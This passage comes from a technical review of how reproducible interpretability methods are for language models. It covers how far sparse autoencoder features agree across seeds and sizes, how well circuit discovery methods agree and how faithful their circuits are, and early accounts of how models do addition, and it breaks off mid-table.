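The studies disagree about which SAEs are most reproducible. Song and colleagues rank top-k SAEs above ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose rank them below, as do Gerasimov and colleagues. Differences in scoring and tuning may explain this, but a newcomer looking for a reproducible SAE would still get conflicting advice.

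### The same subspace with different axes

Two SAEs can also represent the same activations using different directions. If the activations vary within a plane, one SAE might cover it with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane using two latents with positive coefficients. But the closest directions from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no pair would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7.

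Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the disagreement between seeds is of this kind. They found the subspace that best fits the directions of one SAE's unstable latents, and it fit the unstable latents of other SAEs nearly as well. They also built an artificial dictionary with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but a typical latent for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

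This is still agreement, but a weaker kind. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents effectively occupy more than 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 60 per cent. Agreement between two SAEs on a subspace this large is much weaker than agreement on a latent for Supreme Court citations. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their experiments don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

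Their other finding is more reassuring for people who use SAEs. Deleting unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when they deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the unstable ones being active less often. The unstable latents also tended to track surface details. Descriptions of them used the word "substring" 38.9 per cent of the time, against 11.3 per cent for stable ones. These results might suggest that the latents that matter most are the ones that recur.

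### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important latents are often less likely than random ones to have a match in another run. They ranked each latent by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set it to zero. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

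The cause is *massive activations*, a peculiarity of transformers in which a few coordinates take enormous values at a few positions in the text. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variation in the activations lies along a single direction $v$. An SAE has to reconstruct $v$ to get a low error, and a top-k SAE can do so in infinitely many ways.

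For example, suppose the activation is $60v$. One latent that points along $v$ could reconstruct it with a coefficient of 60. So could two latents that each point partly sideways, along some perpendicular direction $u$:

$$50\,(0.6v + 0.8u) + 50\,(0.6v - 0.8u) = 60v$$

The sideways parts cancel, so any $u$ works. If another run picks a $u$ perpendicular to the first, its latents have a similarity of only 0.36 with those of the first run. Deleting one of the pair leaves $30v + 40u$, which is far off along both $v$ and $u$. The deleted latent therefore looks very important, even though its sideways part was an arbitrary result of the random seed.

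This also explains part of the difference between types of SAE. Training a ReLU SAE penalises the sum of its coefficients, which is 100 for the pair and 60 for the single latent, so it favours the single latent. Top-k SAEs have no such penalty. ReLU SAEs in this study shared 95 to 100 per cent of their 50 most important latents in every model. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty of the same kind to a top-k SAE for GPT-2, the shared percentage rose from 6.4 to 94.9, with almost no change in reconstruction or sparsity.

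They also trained SAEs on activations from which they had removed the dominant direction, and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Across the whole dictionary, though, two SAEs still shared only 44–68 per cent of their latents. Massive activations therefore explain the strange behaviour of the top-ranked latents, which make up about 1 per cent of the total, but not most of the disagreement between seeds. The two Gemma models in the study, where the direction is less dominant, never had the problem with top latents.

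The same direction can make reconstruction look much better than it is. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

### A latent for S that misses "short"

Using a different random seed is the smallest change a researcher can make. Changing the dictionary size also raises the question of whether latents are basic units.

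Larger SAEs often have several narrow latents where a smaller SAE has one broad latent, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In one SAE for Gemma-2 2B, for example, one latent activates on words that begin with a capital L and another on words that begin with a lowercase l. This is fairly harmless, because someone who looks at both latents can see that the feature has split.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a worse problem. In another SAE for the same model, latent 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score is 0.81, a measure that falls when the latent misses S-words or includes other words. But it isn't active on "short". Latent 1085 is active instead, and its label would be "the word *short*".

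Latent 1085 still gives the model the information that "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe to find the direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085 points only slightly along this direction, about a fifth as much as latent 6510 does, but on "short" it is about five times as active as latent 6510 would normally be, so the two contributions are about equal. Deleting latent 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When the team first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

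They call this *feature absorption*, and the sparsity penalty explains it. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", so that the activation for "short" is $s + t$. With a separate latent for each direction, the SAE needs two active latents whose coefficients add up to 2. With one latent in the direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$, it needs a single coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The SAE can reduce the penalty this way because every occurrence of "short" is also a word that starts with S. In a small artificial example, an SAE recovered four independent features perfectly, but absorption appeared once one feature could occur only with another.

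Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption makes labels unreliable in a way that is hard to notice. Someone checking the texts on which latent 6510 is most active would find words that start with S in all of them, and would not notice that "short" is missing. Two SAEs may also absorb different words, so that their "starts with S" latents partly overlap without either containing the other, which Kuhn's no-overlap rule forbids.

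### Are latents basic units?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set out what a positive answer would require. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into others). The experiments with seeds test uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues devised tests for completeness and atomicity.

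*SAE stitching* tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding latents from a larger SAE for GPT-2 and checking whether the reconstruction gets better or worse. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information that the smaller SAE missed. One that worsens it duplicates information the smaller SAE already had, so it has to replace an old latent. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE mostly improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete at each step from 768 latents up to 12,288.

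Some of the replacement latents resembled several of the old ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine, one for each combination, and use one. The larger SAE's description is sparser, even though "blue square" is hardly a more basic unit than "blue".

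To test whether this happens in practice, they trained *meta-SAEs*, which break down the directions of another SAE's latents the way an ordinary SAE breaks down activations. A latent for Einstein was split into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This is good evidence against the idea that bigger dictionaries lead to features that can't be broken down further. It is weaker evidence about the network, because a direction can be a sum of others without the network using the parts separately. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

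*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) seriously challenges this conclusion. It assumes that activations are sparse sums of atomic features, and proves that larger SAEs should then recover more of these features, starting with the most common. If so, many latents in a small SAE should persist in every larger one, and broad features that disappear through splitting should reappear once the dictionary is large enough.

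They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, the typical figure was 1 per cent. The theory's oddest prediction also held in some cases. As the SAEs grew, the best latent for the prefix "a" first got worse at picking it out and then better.

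Peng and colleagues found that this dip vanished when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones. Much of what looks like splitting may therefore come from setting the sparsity limit too tight. Their results don't refute the earlier ones, since 30 per cent of the directions still fail to persist and an embedding of a whole text may be tidier than the activation at a single word. Nobody yet knows whether the same SAEs would do as well on the middle layers of a chatbot. But the claim that SAEs only get more fragmented as they grow now looks too strong.

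### What each design assumes

Peng and colleagues' proof depends on features being single directions, and some apparently aren't. Leask and colleagues mention earlier research in which GPT-2's activations for the days of the week formed a circle, much like the numbers in the modular-addition network. An SAE has to cover a circle with several directions, and their placement is partly arbitrary. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues made the general point in 2026 that a concept with several dimensions can have many equally valid sets of latents, so we should expect different seeds to give different sets.

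*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that every SAE design contains an assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space. An SAE tends to find the concepts that fit its assumption and miss the others. For example, a top-k SAE activates the same number of latents for every token, which suits a network where every token needs about the same number of directions.

The experiments on massive activations support the argument. The network was GPT-2 throughout, yet a small change in the penalty determined whether its most important latents recurred in 6 or 95 per cent of comparisons. If two research groups use different designs and get different features, the difference may come from the designs rather than the network. Finding the same features with designs that make different assumptions would be much better evidence about the network than agreement between seeds.

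### SAEs on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 experiment by Heap and colleagues on randomly initialised transformers as evidence that SAEs can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

Reproducibility is a better check. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, but nearly all the stable latents disappeared and most latents became unstable. In the trained GPT-2, a large stable group remained across a wide range of matching thresholds. So the stable latents depend on something the network learned in training. They could still describe information that the network carries but doesn't use, as a probe can.

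### Against probes and simple steering

A probe is the obvious alternative to an SAE for detecting a concept that someone can already name. Chanin and colleagues compared the two on detecting the first letters of words in Gemma-2 2B. They trained a probe for each of the 26 letters and compared it with the most similar SAE latent. No SAE they tried did as well as the probes. SAEs with few active latents tended to miss words that began with the letter, while those with many tended to include words that didn't. The probes had the advantage of labelled examples, but anyone who wanted to detect first letters would have those too.

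Broader comparisons in 2025 had the same result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes built on SAE latents where ordinary probes struggle, such as when data is scarce or labels are wrong. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods didn't consistently improve performance. *AxBench* compared methods for detecting concepts in Gemma-2 models and steering the models towards them. Prompting worked best for steering, and SAEs weren't competitive at either task. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and made SAE research a lower priority.

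Poor choice of latents may explain some of the steering failures. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the 50 most important latents. Leaving out latents aligned with the dominant direction raised the success rate from zero under the usual ranking to 9.0 per cent in GPT-2, 31.9 per cent in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Even in Pythia-1.4B, the method still failed about two-thirds of the time, so prompting would be a better choice where it works.

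Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Peng and co-authors argued in 2025 that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts and shouldn't be expected to be the best way to act on known ones. An SAE can find concepts that researchers would not think to train a probe for, such as country names in Supreme Court citations.

The reply is fair, but it leaves open what researchers have discovered when they find a promising SAE latent. They usually look for latents whose activity correlates with some behaviour, then change them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether the first step predicts the effect of the second. One example, which they picked after the main analysis, is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Deleting the latent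 that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

They compared such scores with the expected first-order effect of the intervention:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla F(h)\right]$$

Here $\Delta(h)$ is the change to the activation $h$, $F$ is the model's output score for the answer, and the gradient $\nabla F(h)$ is how quickly that score changes with each coordinate of $h$. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt. Across four model-SAE pairs, this kind of calculation correctly predicted whether deleting a single latent would raise or lower the score in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for predictions from linear probes.

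The probes use only the last position in the prompt, so they predict no change for a latent that is active only at earlier positions. A rate below 50 per cent, which seems worse than guessing, therefore need not mean that they predicted changes in the wrong direction.

Guo and colleagues also prove that the problem extends beyond one kind of probe. The activations from a set of prompts cover only some directions. Two networks could behave identically on all of those prompts but respond in opposite ways to a push in a direction the prompts don't cover. No score based only on the observed activations and outputs can distinguish the two networks. In Guo and colleagues' data, nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the covered directions, partly because each group had at most eleven prompts.

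So the defence works for someone who wants to know which concepts occur in a body of text, or who wants ideas to test. It doesn't support the claim that the network uses what the SAE found. To support that claim, the researcher has to change the latent and see how the output changes, and should probably train a second SAE to see whether the same latent appears again.

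## Do circuit methods find the same circuits?

Circuits should be easier to reproduce than features, because everyone who looks for circuits in GPT-2 small works with the same 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, whereas two people who train SAEs on it get different dictionaries. The most direct test so far compares two automated methods that both estimate how much patching a given component would change a model's output.

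### Two shortcuts for activation patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for everything it tests. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, and larger models have far more. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients. Let $x$ be the clean sentence, $x'$ the corrupted one, $a_c$ the activation of component $c$, and $L$ the log-probability of the right answer. The estimate is

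$$\big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

This estimate multiplies the change in the activation by the slope of the output at the clean sentence. It goes wrong when the slope there is close to zero but a larger change to the activation would affect the output.

Hanna and colleagues' remedy is *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over several points:

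1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Blend the two sentences' input vectors in several proportions, usually five.
3. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradient at every component.
4. Average the gradients and multiply by the difference between the saved activations.

If $z$ and $z'$ are the input vectors of the clean and corrupted sentences and there are $m$ blends, the score is

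$$\big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

(The original version scores the connections between components, but the same calculation works for the components themselves.)

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced *relevance patching* (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. It replaces the model's gradient with one from a simplified copy that produces the same output. The copy's backward pass treats the attention weights and rescaling factors as constants, and each nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number (the function's output divided by its input). Where the model multiplies two signals, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the product twice.

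A hypothetical unit shows how the methods can differ. Its output equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. On the clean sentence, its input is 3.

| Input on the corrupted sentence | True change in output | Attribution patching | EAP-IG, five blends | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.2 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Attribution patching misses the change in the top row because the unit's slope is zero at an input of 3. EAP-IG gets close, and would get closer with more blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. RelP always multiplies the change in input by 1/3, which is the unit's output of 1 divided by its input of 3. The result is exact when the corrupted input is 0 but wrong when it is 1.5.

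Both methods improve on plain attribution patching. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits on many of their six tasks in GPT-2 small, although circuits from full activation patching were sometimes even more faithful. Jafari and colleagues scored components on 100 pairs of IOI sentences in eight models. For MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated with those from activation patching at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. They also found that RelP and integrated gradients produced similarly faithful circuits for subject–verb agreement in a small Pythia model.

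### Two circuits for the same task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran EAP-IG and RelP on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy set and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions.

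For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10 per cent of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons. The models have 234 to 1,188 components but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

Li and Subramani judged circuits by their consistency and specificity. They measured consistency by *reuse*, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity by the *specificity gap*, which is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task lost, on average, when they deleted its own circuit than when they deleted another task's.

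| | EAP-IG, components | RelP, components | EAP-IG, neurons | RelP, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Overlap between different tasks (Jaccard) | 0.56 | about 0.38 | at most 0.12 | at most 0.12 |
| Overlap with the other method on the same task (Jaccard) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Component circuits recur from one example to the next, but they barely differ between tasks. In one Gemma model, EAP-IG returned identical circuits for true-or-false logic and IOI. Neuron circuits do differ between tasks, but few of their neurons recur across examples.

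Li and Subramani don't apply Campbell and Fiske's test, but they report most of the overlaps it needs. At the component level, the circuits fail the test, because the method used is a better guide to a circuit's components than the task is. Circuits found by different methods for the same task have an overlap index of 0.23. This is well above the chance level of about 0.05, and means that two circuits of equal size share about 37 per cent of their components. But two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks share about 72 per cent, and two RelP circuits for different tasks share about 55 per cent.

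For neurons, by contrast, the two methods overlap more on the same task (0.16) than different tasks do on average (at most 0.12 in any model). The difference is small, though chance would produce an overlap of only about 0.005 for circuits with 1 per cent of the neurons. Some overlap between tasks is also to be expected, because the two sets of science questions come from the same benchmark and share many neurons. Even so, the two methods agree on little more than a quarter of the neurons in a circuit.

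There is no comparison of one method's circuit for one task with the other method's circuit for a different task. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 0.23 is specific to the task and how much comes from both methods tending to select certain components regardless of task.

### What the component circuits contain

The high overlap between tasks might be real. Llama-3.2-3B's six EAP-IG circuits all share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, whatever the task. The MLP blocks probably do general work that every task needs, such as storing facts. Li and Subramani suggest that this kind of reuse may help models generalise.

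But shared machinery can't explain everything, because EAP-IG and RelP identified different kinds of components. MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models, while RelP's circuits for the same models were 38 to 81 per cent attention heads. The two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

Part of the disagreement may come from how Li and Subramani ran RelP. They took the gradient at the corrupted sentence and estimated the effect of patching in clean activations, the reverse of the invented example. For the top row of that table, this would estimate a change of 3 when the true change is 1. The comparison is worth repeating with both methods run in the same direction.

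The deletion results at this level also need careful interpretation, because the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains nearly all of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Deleting that many blocks would probably ruin the model's performance on any task. If deleting each circuit has this effect, the specificity gap has to be close to zero. Li and Subramani compare each deletion with deleting random components of the same types from outside the circuit, but a circuit like this leaves too few MLP blocks for that comparison.

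That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap mostly remained small when they kept only the top 5 per cent of components. At 1 per cent, however, the addition circuit was specific in most models. They also tried deleting only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. When these components came from the addition circuit, the models lost 95 per cent of their accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five circuits, the deletions harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more.

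These results weaken an earlier argument that circuits carry over between tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick took the overlap between their circuits for IOI and coloured objects as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, where a shared algorithm is much less likely. Researchers who find that the circuits for two related tasks overlap should first check how much either circuit overlaps with the circuit for an unrelated task.

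All of this evidence comes from models with at most about 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers. Larger models may have room for circuits that are both stable and distinct.

### Faithfulness depends on the test

Low overlap might matter less if both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from plain attribution patching and from EAP-IG both overlapped heavily with reference circuits, but EAP-IG's reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully. They conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness directly rather than infer it from overlap.

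Unfortunately, faithfulness scores depend on how researchers measure them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to alter a whole component, one connection or an entire path;
- what value to put in its place;
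- whether to alter every token position or only some;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

How well a circuit scores can depend on the value used to replace the components it leaves out. Suppose a component outputs 10 on every sentence in the dataset and an extra 1 when the right answer is "Mary". On a "Mary" sentence, setting it to zero removes 11, most of which has nothing to do with the choice of name. Patching in its value from a sentence where the answer is "John" removes only the extra 1. A circuit that leaves this component out may therefore fail with zeros and do well with patching, because with zeros it also has to supply the constant 10.

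The IOI circuit has a similar mismatch. Wang and colleagues identified particular routes between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads, which leaves open other routes between the circuit's heads that they had not included. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes of this kind could substantially alter faithfulness scores for the IOI circuit and others. A score of 87 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation produced it.

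Some later researchers have started checking for this. Li and Subramani set deleted components to zero in their main experiments, then repeated the experiments using average values instead. The losses in accuracy correlated at 0.97 for components and at 0.80 or above for neurons, and the conclusions held, which is reassuring, though only about one of the six choices.

### More than one circuit can be faithful

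Even with a fixed test, more than one circuit may pass. In the toy network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two nodes each reproduced the whole behaviour, so two perfectly faithful circuits had nothing in common. The number of such circuits grows quickly in larger networks. If a computation has ten steps and the network has two interchangeable components for each, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally small circuits. Two of them picked at random would share about five of their combined fifteen components, a Jaccard index of 0.33.

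Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, provide an example from a real model, though they were testing something else. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition and for *entity binding*, keeping track of which object goes with which container. A typical prompt puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to complete a sentence about what box D contains. They then ran the method on an equal mixture of the two tasks. Each circuit was the top 5 per cent of the model's connections. They scored the circuits on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit removed.

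| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was as faithful on addition as the circuit found on addition alone, but only 43 per cent of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in the addition circuit. For circuits of equal size, that is a Jaccard index of about 0.27. So more than half of the addition circuit's connections were either unnecessary for its score or replaceable by others.

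Redundancy could also explain some of the conflict between EAP-IG and RelP. Suppose a model can do part of a task through either an MLP block or an attention head, and EAP-IG tends to pick the block while RelP tends to pick the head. Both methods would then find correct but incomplete circuits. Each method's circuits would be similar across tasks but would differ from the other method's, as in Li and Subramani's results.

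Researchers could test this by deleting the components that only EAP-IG found, then those that only RelP found, then both sets together. If either set can compensate for the loss of the other, deleting both should do much more damage than the two separate deletions combined. Li and Subramani split their circuits this way to compare tasks, but not to compare methods.

### One task, several mechanisms

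Rai and colleagues mainly argue that a faithful circuit may combine several mechanisms. A researcher could not tell from the mixed circuit's high scores that the dataset contained two unrelated tasks. The mixed circuit consisted almost entirely of parts from the separate addition and entity-binding circuits: 28 per cent of its connections appeared in both, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither.

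Something similar could happen within a task, since the usual procedure averages scores over all the examples and returns one circuit. To check, they wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, in up to three models. In 43 of the 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

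The seven pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, and they occurred only in IOI and entity binding. A one-way result is harder to interpret, because the circuit for a hard variant may include everything the easy variant needs. The criterion is also strict, because a circuit fails whenever its score falls short by more than the sampling noise. But some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the object in the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth.

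Overlap between circuits was a poor guide to whether they would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs in which each circuit worked on the other's variant, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did.

Rai and colleagues propose clustering examples whose connections have similar EAP-IG scores, then finding a circuit for each cluster and testing whether the circuits behave differently. They treat the clusters as hypotheses, because the model may use the same mechanism on two examples with different scores.

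Franco and colleagues avoid the averaging by tracing a circuit for each sentence. They gave models the IOI task in four languages. Many of the same components appeared in each language, but the signals passing between them were often specific to one language, a difference that a list of components would have missed. More closely related languages had more similar circuits.

Their method also shows how much a circuit's size can depend on the tracing procedure. An earlier version returned an average of 688 components per IOI sentence in Gemma-2 2B, while the new version returns 87. Removing the signals the new version identifies still stops the heads from attending where they did. Franco and colleagues also report high overlap between their circuits and those from several patching methods, so low agreement isn't inevitable, at least on IOI.

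Li and Subramani found the same kind of variation while tracing SAE latents in Gemma-2 2B. Deleting the 256 latents shared across IOI sentences left the model's accuracy at 100%. Deleting each sentence's own highest-scoring latents cut the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, and that the latents that determine the name vary from sentence to sentence.

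### Neurons or learned features?

Many researchers trace circuits through SAE latents because they expect single neurons to mix too many concepts to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the coordinates of an MLP block's final output. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before the block's second matrix multiplication, where each neuron has its own nonlinearity.

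They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are", not "is". Circuits built from these neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from output coordinates. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP closed most of the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour.

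This is an attractive result for anyone worried about reproducibility. Neurons are part of the network, so there is no second dictionary that another seed could have produced, and no reconstruction error to account for. (RelP also did best of the attribution methods that Arora and colleagues compared on MIB, a shared benchmark.)

Li and Subramani's results for Gemma-2 2B mostly support the comparison. SAE circuits had a specificity gap of 28.3 per cent of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7 per cent for neuron circuits. Mean reuse was higher for SAE circuits, at 17.3 per cent compared with 9.4 per cent, but most of the difference came from addition. Both were far below component circuits, which had at least 91 per cent reuse on every task. Learned features therefore didn't remove the trade-off between consistency and specificity.

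The SAE circuits were about ten times smaller, averaging 226 latents against 2,242 neurons. This is partly due to the cut-off. For each example, Li and Subramani kept 10 per cent of all the neurons, but only 10 per cent of the much smaller set of latents whose activity changed between the clean and corrupted sentences. Still, deleting the smaller circuits did about as much damage, and a person has to read far fewer labels to understand one. The case for SAEs in circuit research now depends more on this convenience than on the claim that neurons can't give sparse circuits.

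### Different circuits, one algorithm?

Two circuits may carry out the same steps with different components, so one could answer all these disagreements by arguing that which parts a circuit uses doesn't matter. The clock and the pizza are related in roughly this way, and Tigges and colleagues found that the heads in a circuit could change during training while its algorithm stayed the same.

Arora and colleagues offer promising evidence that different methods can find similar circuits. A model can answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, Austin. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues traced this reasoning in another model using *cross-layer transcoders*, sparse learned replacements for MLP blocks, and found groups of features for steps such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Arora and colleagues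 traced 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups that matched the earlier ones. Changing the activity of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states.

Researchers reached the same account in two models using two kinds of unit, which is better evidence of convergence than any of the overlaps above. But Arora and colleagues already knew the earlier categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, so they might have found a match even if the rest of the circuit did something else. A stronger test would have people sort the neurons without seeing the earlier categories, and would measure how much of the behaviour the other 234 neurons account for.

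A claim that two circuits implement the same algorithm needs to specify intermediate steps and predict what happens when someone interferes with them, because at a high enough level any two circuits that give the right answer do the same thing. For the capitals question, researchers could find one circuit made of neurons and another made of transcoder features in the same model. They could then copy the activity of the "state" neurons from a run about Miami into the run about Dallas. If those neurons carry the intermediate answer, the model should output "Tallahassee". Copying the "state" features instead should have the same effect. Changing the neurons should also change any of those features that come later in the computation.

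If the model has memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, changing the supposed intermediate step should make little difference to its answer, which would count against the claim. If the neurons pass the test and the features don't, the two circuits don't describe the same algorithm, even if both are faithful and a person would give their parts the same labels.

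## Do the three approaches agree about one behaviour?

More teams have probably tried to explain addition than any other behaviour in full-sized language models. Their accounts involve waves, a helix, a bag of heuristics and two parallel paths. The sum 36 + 59 = 95 is useful for comparing these accounts because it needs a carry.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found a nearly straight line of numbers inside GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion weights. A model could add simply by moving further along such a line. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers this way themselves, they got under 20 per cent of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets over 80 per cent. Small errors in position can change the answer, so the model must have something more precise.

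Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found a candidate. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7 per cent right, and measured how much each attention layer and MLP block raised the score of every possible answer. Plotted along the number line, these contributions were mostly a few regular waves. A wave with period 2 raises the scores of all the even numbers or all the odd ones, and a wave with period 10 raises the scores of numbers with a particular last digit. Waves with very long periods raise the scores of all numbers near the answer.

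To see whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs. The model's accuracy afterwards was:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly works out its remainders. The bottom row complicates the claim about attention. Removing the short waves lowers performance by 21 points in attention and 2 in the MLP blocks, but by 73 in both together, so each can compensate for much of the other's loss. Zhou and colleagues accept that both help work out the remainders.

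Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the waves and the line into one shape. In their model of the activation at a number $a$,

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right]^{\mathsf T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the activations. Each period $T$ gives a circle, and the number's angle on it is $360a/T$ degrees. A circle combined with a line is a helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on every circle, which is the clock algorithm that small networks learn for modular addition. For 36 + 59 it goes like this:

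| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | Sums that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
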